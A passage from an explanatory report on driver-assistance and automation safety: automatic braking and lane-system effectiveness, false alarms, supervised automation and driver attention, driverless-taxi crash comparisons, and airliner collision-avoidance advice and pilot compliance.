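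PARTS used a method called quasi-induced exposure, which uses how often cars are hit from behind as a proxy for how much they are driven. Police reports don't record the amount of driving, but cars that spend more time in traffic should be hit from behind more often, whatever safety systems they have.

| | Hit the vehicle in front | Hit from behind |
|---|---|---|
| Cars with automatic braking | 115,248 | 364,432 |
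| Cars without it | 467,649 | 618,350 |

Cars with automatic braking hit the vehicle in front 32 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, compared with 76 times for cars without it, a reduction of 58%. After PARTS adjusted for differences such as the driver's age, the weather and the age of the car, the estimated reduction was 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 50%.

The narrow interval covers only random error. If automatic braking still makes a car 20% more likely to be hit from behind, as Cicchino found, the method counts those extra crashes as extra driving, and the true reduction would be about 39%. PARTS has also measured driving directly from mileage records. According to NHTSA's *PARTS*, that study found a 50% reduction, compared with 48% using the crash-based method, so this bias is probably small in newer cars.

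Differences between buyers who choose the system and those who don't should also matter less now that most new cars have it as standard. The remaining problem is that new cars tend to crash less for other reasons, so PARTS lowered its estimates for models from 2020 onwards.

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) breaks the result down by severity:

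| Worst injury in the crash | Reduction with automatic braking | 95% interval | Crashes by cars with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any or none | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% | 115,223 |
| Moderate or worse | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% | 8,375 |
| Serious or fatal | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% | 1,064 |

PARTS suggests that the worst crashes often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems aren't designed to handle. But the technology has improved. The overall reduction in crashes of all severities rose from 45.5% in cars from 2015–2017 to 51.6% in cars from 2021–2023.

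These figures don't separate the effect of the warning from that of automatic braking, because every car with automatic braking in the PARTS data also had forward collision warning. Too few of the newer models had only the warning for a separate analysis, so the comparison with warnings alone still relies on older cars. The share of cars with forward collision warning rose from 12.8% in the 2015 model year to 94% in the 2023 model year, according to PARTS's *Market Penetration Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2024).

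Automatic braking works less well in the dark, on wet roads, on bends and in heavier vehicles. Slippery roads lengthen the stopping distance. If the tyres' grip limits deceleration to 4 m/s², a car doing 100 km/h needs 96 metres to stop, so braking that starts 48 metres from a stationary obstacle is much too late to avoid hitting it.

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) found that cars with automatic braking made up an unusually large share of rear-end crashes involving older drivers, bends or wintry roads. The study didn't measure effectiveness directly, but its results suggest the same weaknesses.

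The benefit for pedestrians is smaller and less certain. PARTS found that automatic braking with pedestrian detection reduced crashes with pedestrians and cyclists by 9% (3–14%). IIHS's *Advanced driver assistance* cites a separate study that found a 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes.

### Drifting out of the lane

The same choice between advice and control arises when a car drifts sideways. *Estimating the Real-World Benefits of Lane Departure Warning and Lane Keeping Assist* distinguishes lane-departure warning, which alerts a driver who is crossing the edge of the lane, from lane-keeping assistance, which steers the car back. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond to a warning, a car drifting at half a metre per second moves another 75 centimetres, which is harmless if the road has a wide hard shoulder but dangerous if there is a ditch beside the lane.

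PARTS counted crashes in which a single car left the road, and compared cars that had lane systems with cars that didn't. Lane centring, in the last column, steers continuously. The brackets show 95% intervals.

| | Warning only | Warning and lane keeping | Warning, lane keeping and lane centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7) | 5.3% (3.1 to 7.4) | 4.4% (1.3 to 7.4) |
| Moderate injury or worse | 5% (−0.7 to 9.4) | 9.2% (5.1 to 13.2) | 10.6% (4.9 to 15.9) |
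| Serious or fatal injury | Not significant | Not significant | 12% (0.9 to 21.2) |
| Crashes by cars with the system | 19,399 | 29,414 | 16,570 |

Cars with only a warning may have crashed no less often than cars with neither a warning nor steering intervention. But the intervals overlap, so this is only weak evidence that steering intervention works better than a warning. Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, based on a visit to the institute, describes lane-departure warnings as beneficial. The PARTS data are compatible with a small benefit.

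The effect on deaths could be larger. NHTSA used a national database of fatal crashes from 2016 to 2022 and estimated that vehicle models with lane-keeping assistance were 24% less likely to be involved in fatal crashes where a single vehicle left the road. The interval runs from 2% to 42%, so the effect could range from trivial to very large.

The PARTS method also suits lane systems less well than automatic braking. Cars get hit from behind mostly in traffic, but run-off-road crashes often happen on fast rural roads. Two cars with the same number of rear impacts may therefore have faced very different risks of running off the road.

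### Why most alarms are false

When real threats are rare, even a very good detector gives mostly false alarms. If it flags 99% of real threats and 1% of harmless moments, and one moment in 1,000 is a real threat, only about 9% of its alarms are real.

Catching the last 1% of threats would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would make about half the alarms real. To make 99% of them real, the rate would have to fall to 0.001%.

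A warning can seem like a false alarm to the driver even when the car has correctly detected a hazard. The car can measure the distance to a queue of traffic, but it may not detect that the driver has already seen the queue and is about to brake. A warning has to come early enough for an inattentive driver to react, and at that point many attentive drivers haven't braked yet.

In an invented example, 1,000 drivers approach stopped traffic and one of them hasn't noticed it. At 3.2 seconds before the collision, 200 drivers haven't started braking, so a warning given then sounds 200 times, though only one driver needs it. By 1.7 seconds, all but five have braked. Automatic braking that waits until then intervenes five times, and one of those interventions is necessary. The sensor is equally good in both cases, but automatic braking intervenes unnecessarily less often because it can wait for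 most drivers to brake on their own. A warning system can't wait that long, because the driver who needs help would have no time to respond.

It makes sense to combine warnings with automatic braking. The system can warn early, despite more false alarms, because each one does little harm. It can then delay braking until there are fewer harmless explanations for what it detects.

### Drivers who switch systems off

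Drivers who hear mostly unnecessary alarms may decide to silence them. An Australian study that the insurer IAG published with Queensland University of Technology in August 2026 found that 60% of drivers turn off driver aids. It combined a survey of 2,024 drivers, a road test with 50 and an analysis of 100,000 crashes. Hines reports that 57% of drivers use the aids regularly, so some people must do both. Muting the lane warning on one narrow road is different from disabling every aid, and the 60% figure doesn't show how many people turn off emergency braking in particular.

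The study also found that each system reduced the crashes it was designed to prevent. Lane keeping cut sideswipes by up to 40%, and automatic braking cut head-on crashes by up to 21%. These are presumably the most favourable results, so they are poor estimates of the average benefit.

IAG commissioned a further estimate that driver aids could prevent about 7,850 of Australia's roughly 40,000 serious road casualties each year. According to the headline on Hines's article, this would happen if drivers kept the systems on, but the estimate also depends on every car having them. Keeping the systems on in cars that already have them could therefore prevent only some of the 7,850 casualties.

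A November 2026 survey suggests that annoyance is common in Germany too. AUTO BILD's *Assistenzsysteme im Auto* reports that only 35% of drivers are "very satisfied" with their driver aids and that false alarms reduce acceptance. Some of the other 65% may still be fairly satisfied.

The weak results for lane systems could be partly due to drivers switching them off. PARTS has data on which systems each car left the factory with, but not on whether they were on when it crashed, and it cites earlier research showing that drivers use lane keeping less than other aids. If only half of drivers left lane keeping on, and they were otherwise like everyone else, a measured reduction of 5% would mean a 10% reduction for those who used it. Even if only a quarter used it, the figure would be 20%, still far below the 49% for automatic braking. Switching off is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

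The measured figure is more useful to a regulator deciding whether to require a system, because how well a system works depends partly on whether drivers leave it on. Even a perfect warning won't save many lives if it annoys people into disabling it. The argument over Europe's speed warnings also showed this.

### When the car brakes for nothing

Automatic braking has its own false alarms, known as phantom braking, in which the car brakes hard for a nonexistent danger. CarExpert's *Yes, this safety tech has really reduced car crashes* mentions reports of it in some models. In 2022, NHTSA opened investigations into complaints of unexpected braking in Honda and Tesla cars. Complaints show that the problem exists but not how often, because most drivers who experience it probably never report it.

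Drivers can often override automatic braking by pressing the accelerator, but they need time to react when the system brakes by mistake, just as they need time to react to a warning. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 100 km/h slows to 57 km/h in the 1.5 seconds its driver takes to respond. If the driver then holds that speed, a following driver with the same reaction time and brakes needs a gap of at least 18 metres to avoid a crash, and many people leave less.

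Phantom braking can also occur many times for every crash the system prevents. Suppose a driver would cause one rear-end crash in 50 years, and automatic braking prevents half of such crashes. If the car brakes for nothing once a year, it does so 100 times for every crash it prevents. That could still be worthwhile if nearly all the false stops are harmless, but the driver will remember them and may never experience the benefit.

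The crash counts include at least some of the harm from false activations. If a driver lost control during a phantom stop and hit the vehicle in front, the crash would count against the system. But under the PARTS method, a crash in which the car is hit from behind would not, which is why the mileage-based check matters. On present evidence, the benefits of automatic braking are clearly much larger than this harm.

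### America's delayed braking rule

In the United States, carmakers have put automatic braking on nearly all new passenger vehicles without a legal requirement. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that all 20 companies that made a voluntary pledge have fulfilled it, including for heavy pickups and vans up to 10,000 pounds.

In 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule requiring cars to have both a collision warning and automatic braking. According to Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, the rule requires the brakes to intervene at up to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. It was due to apply to major carmakers from September 2029.

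On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying the deadline for its automatic emergency braking mandate from 2029 to September 2031, with an extra year for small manufacturers. The delay is not final, despite the title of the announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The public will have 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and as of early December 2026, the 2029 deadline still stands.

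NHTSA says automatic braking has improved less than the agency expected. In preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year couldn't consistently avoid collisions at high speed or in poor light. The agency has asked for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking.

False activations are harder to avoid at higher speeds. To stop from 90 mph at 8 m/s², a car needs about 101 metres and must start braking 2.5 seconds before it would hit the obstacle. At that point, an attentive driver might still be planning to steer round it. Moving two metres sideways takes only about 0.9 seconds at a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², so the car would have to brake well before it could tell whether the driver was going to swerve. Braking later would cause fewer false activations but would only make the crash less severe, not prevent it.

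Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, and especially puzzling because the government is trying to speed up the arrival of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking. The comparison is partly fair, but a self-driving car can have more expensive sensors than an ordinary one, and it has no human driver whose actions it must predict.

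Nearly all new cars already brake automatically, so the delay would mostly affect how well they brake at high speed and in the dark. Crashes in those conditions are harder to prevent, but a warning would be a poor substitute for automatic braking, because the driver also has less time to react at high speed and may see no better than the car at night.

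## Cars that drive themselves, with and without a supervising human

Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, but supervised automation, such as Ford's BlueCruise, General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving, can control the car for much of a journey. These systems reverse the roles of an advisory system, because the machine acts and the human judges whether it is acting well. Some taxis, such as those run by Waymo, have no human driver.

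### The trouble with watching

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave people with whatever remains. Her examples came mainly from industrial plants, with some from aircraft. The remaining work is usually to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and she gave several reasons to expect people to do this badly:

- Even highly motivated people can't keep watching something on which very little happens for more than about half an hour.
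- Skills fade without practice, yet the operator takes over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.
- A person needs time to build up a picture of what is going on. Plant operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this.
- The computer has the job because it decides better than the operator, so the operator is poorly placed to tell when its decisions are wrong. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

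An alarm can automate some of the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Driving is easier to supervise than an industrial plant in one respect, because a driver who sees the car heading for a wall needs no special knowledge to recognise that something is wrong. But the driver may have only two seconds to work out what has happened, compared with minutes for a plant operator.

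Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human help, may require the most operator training. Improving a machine can also fail to improve safety, as an invented example shows. Suppose that once every 10,000 miles a car makes a mistake that will cause a crash unless the driver catches it, and the driver misses 4% of these mistakes. The car will crash four times per million miles. Now suppose the car becomes five times better, making one such mistake every 50,000 miles. Someone who drives an hour a day at 60 mph will see one about every two years. If this driver has stopped paying much attention and misses 20% of them, there will still be four crashes per million miles.

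If the car improves to one mistake every 500,000 miles, it will crash only twice per million miles even if the driver is asleep. Supervision is therefore most troublesome when the car drives well enough that the driver gets bored but still makes too many mistakes to go unsupervised.

A meta-analysis of 18 experiments, mostly with students and not about driving, tested for this tradeoff. It ranked the systems in each experiment by how much they automated, then used Kendall's tau to compare the ranks with how well people did. Tau runs from −1 (more automation always goes with a lower result) to +1 (more automation always goes with a higher result).

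| Outcome | All experiments | Those that moved from informing to deciding or acting |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | +0.68 |
| Performance after it broke down | −0.34 | −0.90 |
| Workload | −0.24 | |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 | |

More automation helped while it worked but did harm when it failed. The harm was greatest when systems went from informing people to choosing actions for them. But only two of the six experiments in the last column seem to have measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks. Tau also measures only how consistently results rise or fall, not how large the changes are. More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning consider complex systems essentially unpredictable and doubt that anyone can deduce from such data how people will perform in them.

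### What drivers do while the car drives

Studies of drivers largely support Bainbridge's argument. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants, about half of them on real roads. Drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things when supervised automation was on. Their mental workload didn't change significantly, so the systems may not make driving less tiring.

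Driver disengagement can grow with experience. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, people using Volvo's Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

In a later Volvo study, 29 people each borrowed a car for four weeks. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), all three groups of drivers ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the automation on. These activities increased during the month in two groups and stayed above 30% of the time throughout in the third.

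Carmakers try to prevent this with reminders. IIHS also reports a study of 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month, covering just over 12,000 miles with its Autopilot system on. Autopilot checked for small forces on the steering wheel and gave a warning when it detected none. It gave 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. In about half of these cases, the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough.

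Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, but the rate at which they escalated to stronger alarms fell by 64%. Drivers had learned to silence the reminders by nudging the wheel before the alarms escalated. Over the same period, drivers looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often around the time of the warnings.

One driver caused 12 of the 16 cases in which the system went through every alarm and locked the driver out, so drivers clearly vary a lot. The percentages are rough because they come from only 14 people.

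Keeping drivers physically involved might work better than reminding them. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver makes small steering corrections, while General Motors' and Tesla's stop centring the car in its lane, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation* describes an online survey of 1,260 owners, in which those whose systems allowed such corrections were 40% to 48% less likely to take their hands off the wheel in stressful situations. Survey answers are weak evidence of what people do on the road, though. Ford's system was also involved in two fatal crashes despite allowing these corrections.

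### Crashes under supervision

In February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph on a Texas motorway at night with BlueCruise on. The car ahead swerved around a Honda that had stopped in the lane. The Ford hit the Honda and killed its driver. The following week, another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia, killing both drivers. In both crashes, neither the Ford nor the person in its driver's seat braked or steered away before the impact.

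The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that the driver in Texas was distracted by the car's screen and relied too much on the automation. The driver in Philadelphia was impaired, probably using a phone, and driving at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone.

Ford's cars use a camera to check where the driver is looking. But a brief glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction warning, so a driver could look away repeatedly without triggering it. The camera also couldn't tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight. The NTSB criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off emergency braking, and for not requiring active speed assistance while BlueCruise was in use.

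The crashes show how the safeguards can fail together. Emergency braking probably didn't help because it couldn't handle approaching a stationary car at high speed in the dark. A driver at 74.7 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 120 metres to stop. An attentive driver might have stopped in time or swerved, as the driver ahead did, and the human was supposed to be watching for this kind of rare event.

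Two crashes can't show whether supervised automation is more dangerous than ordinary driving. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) looked for a safety benefit in police-reported crashes from 17 states. On motorways, BMWs with supervised automation did not have a significantly lower rate of lane-departure crashes than BMWs that only corrected the steering when the car drifted. Nissan Rogues with supervised automation crashed less on motorways, but also on roads with limits of 35 mph or below, where drivers would rarely use it. The most likely explanation is that the cars or their owners differed in some other way.

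These were older systems, from the 2013 to 2019 model years, and the data didn't show whether they were on when a car crashed. The possible benefit is also small, because interstates had only 10% of American crashes in 2021, though they carried 26% of the mileage. Even if supervised automation halved crashes on those roads, the total would fall by just 5%.

The institute doesn't seem to have changed its view since. In June 2026, its senior vice president for vehicle research told Motor1 that the institute saw no benefit from adaptive cruise control and lane centring. But Cicchino's study didn't find that the systems increased crashes. The machine's steadier driving may roughly offset the driver's wandering attention. If so, supervised automation is a convenience rather than a safety feature. The evidence that emergency braking improves safety is much stronger.

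### Who is responsible

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) contains the main international rules for supervised automation, which it calls a "driver control assistance system". The driver must permanently monitor the road and the system and is always responsible for controlling the car, even when the system starts a manoeuvre such as a lane change by itself.

The carmaker must design the car to check that the driver has hands on the wheel, eyes on the road or both. If the driver seems disengaged, the car must give warnings and, if the driver doesn't respond, bring itself to a stop. The carmaker must also provide training materials, though regulators can't guarantee that drivers read them.

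The regulation's introduction contains much of Bainbridge's argument. It acknowledges that drivers are likely to supervise a system less as it gets better, and that the car can detect physical signs of disengagement but not a wandering mind. Yet the rules make the driver responsible for supervision, which people are known to do badly, and rely on the driver's continued involvement to compensate when the system can't follow every local traffic law.

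National law still decides who pays or goes to prison after a crash, because the regulation covers the approval of vehicles and isn't intended to set requirements for drivers. Investigators can also find fault with both the driver and the vehicle, as they did with the Ford drivers and Ford's monitoring camera.

Advertising makes the division of responsibility harder to understand. Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 1,000 transport specialists, two-thirds of whom thought that advertising overstated what driver-assistance systems could do. A brake manufacturer paid for the survey, but the UN rules address the same concern by discouraging carmakers from using terms that national authorities consider misleading.

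These questions have become a political dispute in Europe over Tesla's system. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), the road safety group ETSC objected that a committee meeting behind closed doors could soon allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads across the EU. The committee would be acting on approval from one country, the Netherlands. ETSC also wrote to EU transport ministers in June 2026, after a crash in the United States that it believed showed a gap in European oversight.

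New cars usually reach the rest of the EU through an approval in one member country, so ETSC's complaint about a single approval isn't decisive. The kind of road matters more. City streets have pedestrians, cyclists and junctions, so a supervising driver has less time to catch the car's mistakes there than on an empty motorway.

Claims Journal reports a narrower objection from a Swedish transport authority, which recommended voting against the rollout unless Tesla stops the software from exceeding the speed limit. Tesla was still seeking EU-wide approval in July 2026. The Swedish objection is hard to answer because the EU requires new cars to warn or restrain drivers who speed, and it would be odd to let the software in those cars speed.

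### How driverless taxis compare with human drivers

A driverless taxi has no one in the driver's seat to supervise it, so its crash record shows how well the machine drives on its own. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver, and people drove about 222 billion miles in the same areas. The comparison leaves out motorways, which the driverless cars didn't use at the time.

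Companies had to report even trivial bumps to the government, while people often don't report real crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Across all companies, they judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of the 736 incidents. These included 64 crashes involving Waymo's cars in driverless operation.

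| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Difference from human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | −68% | −75% to −60% |
| Hitting the vehicle in front | 2 | −91% | −98% to −63% |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | −40% | −65% to +3% |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | −61% | −74% to −41% |
| Single vehicle | 4 | −85% | −94% to −60% |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | +19% | −62% to +269% |
| Causing non-fatal injury | 14 | −81% | −89% to −68% |

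The overall reduction is too large to be chance. It is still about 67% when the human crash rates are weighted by where Waymo drove, so it isn't an effect of combining cities with different rates. But the reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and Austin had too few crashes for a useful comparison.

Nobody was in the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes, which partly explains the injury figure. Teoh and colleagues point out that this lowers the number of injuries without showing that the car drives better, although having fewer people at risk is still a benefit.

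The study can't show whether driverless cars prevent deaths. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in this period, but at the human rate they would have had only about one over the 50 million miles they drove. Cars with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of driving that far without one.

The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a sober, careful driver would be harder to beat. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, which suggests the two groups drove on different kinds of street. The results cover only Waymo. Another company, Cruise, had to stop its driverless service in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

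Other comparisons also favor Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Kusano and colleagues (2025), using Waymo's own mileage data for 56.7 million miles, found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. In a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers. Compared with people in newer cars with modern driver aids, it still had 86% and 90% fewer.

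The last comparison is the most relevant to advisory systems, because those newer cars can warn their drivers and often brake for them. The reductions in liability claims are probably larger than the 68% reduction in police-reportable crashes because claims mostly count crashes that the insured car caused. In the IIHS study, the Waymo car was clearly or possibly the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes.

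### Should a human check a safer driver?

If a machine drives more safely than a human, letting a human overrule it can cause more crashes than it prevents. Those 10 crashes amount to one per 5 million miles. A supervisor who could avert half of them would prevent one crash per 10 million miles, so supervision would reduce crashes overall only if wrong interventions caused fewer than one in that distance. Human drivers in the same cities had a police-reported crash about every 250,000 miles.

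An alert supervisor might also avoid some of the crashes that other people caused. But the supervisor would have very little to do and, if Bainbridge is right, would soon stop paying attention.

A driver following advice has a harder task than someone supervising a self-driving car, because the advised driver must also drive. Advice would have to prevent about two-thirds of all crashes to match Waymo's record. Forward collision warnings reduced the rear-end crashes they target by 27%, and most estimates for speed-limit advice are far lower.

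This argument applies only where a machine has been shown to drive better alone. It isn't a reason to remove the human from BlueCruise, which can't handle every situation. Waymo's cars also get some human help through remote assistance.

Supporters of advisory systems can reply that a very safe car does little good if hardly anyone travels in it. In the four areas studied, people drove about 4,400 miles for every mile Waymo drove. If each Waymo mile replaced a human-driven one, Waymo prevented roughly 130 police-reportable crashes in four years, while human drivers had about 900,000. Advice that prevented one in 7,000 of those crashes would have prevented about as many as Waymo did.

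Advice is also cheaper, and it can help someone who keeps driving a ten-year-old car, which a driverless taxi does not. Driverless taxis could add to traffic by driving around empty, and Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could cancel some of the safety benefit.

However, the reply is getting weaker. Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, so they drove about three times as far that year as in 2024. The total passed 200 million in February 2026. In June, a UN forum approved new rules for automated driving systems, which should make it easier for such cars to spread.

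### Whether advice solves the attention problem

The arrangements ask very different things of the human:

| Arrangement | The human's job | If attention lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Drive, and respond to alarms | The alarm may bring it back |
| Recommendations | Drive, and decide whether to follow each one | The advice goes to waste, and the usual risks of distraction remain |
| Supervised automation | Watch, and take over within seconds | Usually nothing, until the machine makes a mistake |
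| Driverless taxi | None | Nothing |

Advisory systems avoid the worst of Bainbridge's problem because the driver has to steer and watch the traffic all the time, and so never spends long periods waiting for something to happen. A failure is also less disruptive. If the display goes blank, the driver already has the controls and keeps driving as before.

But a recommendation, unlike a warning, chooses an action for the driver, and in the meta-analysis people coped worst with breakdowns once automation chose actions for them. Drivers who receive advice could similarly lose the habit of choosing a speed, or stop looking for signs because the display always shows the limit. Bainbridge expected people following advice to react more slowly than people acting on their own plans, and to get no practice in thinking for themselves. She also described a study in which computer help made performance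 worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer's.

She thought a computer should not give instructions to someone who merely carries them out, since it could operate a more reliable device directly. This is a serious objection to speed advice for smoothing traffic. If drivers match every recommended speed without question, they do the job of a cruise control, but less accurately. To question a recommendation, they need some independent way of judging it, which the Illinois participants often lacked.

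No one knows how much drivers who receive advice would stop thinking for themselves. The Illinois trials gave people advice for only 200 seconds at a time, whereas the Volvo drivers' attention got worse over a month.

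## Collision-avoidance instructions to airline pilots

Airliners provide the longest record of how people respond to computed advice in a vehicle. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) detects nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks likely, instructs the pilot to climb, descend or level off. It can't move the controls, so it is an advisory system, even though its advice is worded as an order.

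Mid-air collisions above San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 led the United States to require collision-avoidance systems on large aircraft. According to the FAA, the American aviation regulator, the rule has applied to airliners with more than 30 passengers since 1994, and an international requirement followed in 2003.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that large jets now have about one mid-air collision every 650 million flight hours, a rate nearly a hundred times lower than in 1970. Air traffic control also improved over that period, so TCAS explains only part of the decline.

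### From detection to instruction

TCAS works in five steps:

1. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, once every five seconds or, if the threat is greater, every second. Each reply contains the other aircraft's altitude, and the time the reply takes gives its distance.
2. It projects both flight paths forward at constant velocity and calculates when the aircraft will be closest and by how much they will miss.
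3. If the result is worrying, it issues a traffic advisory, which warns the pilots and helps them find the other aircraft by eye.
4. If a collision looks likely, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent and chooses the direction that gives more vertical separation.
5. It then issues a resolution advisory, the gentlest instruction in that direction that gives enough separation.

In an example from Katz and colleagues, a climbing aircraft needs to pass 400 feet (about 120 metres) below another. TCAS recommends descending at 1,500 feet per minute, because stopping the climb would leave too little room and descending at 2,500 would be more than necessary.

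These calculations assume that the pilot starts to respond after five seconds and then accelerates up or down at a quarter of gravitational acceleration. From level flight, a pilot who does this needs about 22.5 seconds to climb or descend 400 feet at the recommended rate. If the pilot takes ten seconds to respond, the aircraft moves only 275 feet in the same 22.5 seconds.

Two aircraft can create the same gap in about 14.5 seconds if one climbs and the other descends. To keep them from both climbing, the TCAS on the aircraft whose radio equipment has the lower identification number selects its instruction first. It then sends the other TCAS a message, "Do Not Climb" or "Do Not Descend", and the second TCAS must select a compatible instruction.

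Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if only one aircraft has it, and by a factor of about 62 if both have it and both crews respond.

### When one crew obeys the controller

Fortune (2015) reports that a DHL cargo plane and a Russian-built charter plane collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, killing 71 people. One crew followed its TCAS, but the other received contradictory instructions from its TCAS and an air traffic controller, and followed the controller.

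Such a split is especially dangerous because TCAS recommends opposite directions to the two crews on the assumption that both will comply. A crew that does the reverse of what it was told therefore moves the same way as the aircraft it needs to avoid. The two-step lane change had the same weakness, since drivers who followed only half of the advice did worse than those who received none.

Current rules require pilots to give TCAS priority over the controller. Once a controller knows a crew is responding to TCAS, the controller must stop giving that aircraft separation instructions. Under American guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that doesn't respond takes responsibility for keeping a safe distance.

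MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes a software change proposed in 2004, after European observers found that TCAS was poor at reversing its instructions when one aircraft didn't follow them. Version 7.1 has better reversal logic. In December 2015, Europe made it compulsory on all aircraft covered by its rules.

### Replacing rules with a table

TCAS relies on many hand-written if-then rules. As air traffic grew, it gave more needless alerts, and engineers found it hard to change one rule without unpredictable effects elsewhere. Its successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules for choosing an instruction with a table of numbers.

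In the version of ACAS X that gives vertical instructions, each entry in the table covers one combination of five values: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous instruction, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. The entry contains a score for each possible instruction, and ACAS X picks the instruction with the best score.

Engineers compute the scores by working backwards from the possible collision, as in the motorway example. At each earlier moment, the program considers each instruction and averages the results over everything that could happen next. The other aircraft may randomly climb faster or slower, and the pilot may respond late.

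In the ACAS X model, a pilot who hasn't yet responded has the same chance of starting to respond in each second. If that chance were one in five, about a third of pilots would still not have responded after five seconds, and about a tenth after ten. ACAS X therefore allows for pilots who don't respond in time, whereas TCAS assumes one fixed delay.

The scores include a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an instruction. An invented example shows the trade-off between these penalties. In it, a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points, and 100 of 10,000 encounters would end in a collision without an alert. Alerting every pilot immediately would reduce this to 10. Waiting five seconds would show that 9,500 of the encounters are harmless, but alerting the other 500 pilots later would leave 15 collisions.

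| Plan | Alerts | Collisions | Average cost if an alert costs 10 | Average cost if an alert costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never alert | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Alert everyone now | 10,000 | 10 | 20 | 11 |
| Wait, then alert if still dangerous | 500 | 15 | 15.5 | 15.05 |

If the penalty for an alert is 10 points, the best plan is to wait, which results in five more collisions but 9,500 fewer alerts. If the penalty is 1 point, the best plan is to alert everyone immediately. Designers can't calculate the right penalty, but the cry-wolf effect gives even those who care only about safety a reason to penalize needless alerts.

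The engineers spent 15 months adjusting ACAS X to balance safety against needless alerts. Some of the resulting behaviour looks odd. If two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the system may delay its instruction until it is clearer which will end up higher. It may give no instruction if neither a climb nor a descent can prevent the collision.

### How often pilots follow the instructions

American crews must follow every resolution advisory unless doing so would be unsafe or they can see the other aircraft and are sure of avoiding it. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) used radar recordings from around large American airports to examine what crews did in 80,955 encounters from 2008 to 2016. In each encounter, the first instruction was to climb or descend.

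Londner and Moss used a lenient test of compliance. They counted pilots as complying if they reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, although TCAS recommends 1,500 feet per minute for these manoeuvres.

| Encounters | Pilots who responded |
|---|---|
| All | 56% |
| Not approaching parallel runways | 62% |
| Approaching parallel runways | 45% |
| Instruction opposed the aircraft's current climb or descent | 29% |
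| Both parallel runways and an opposing instruction | 7% |

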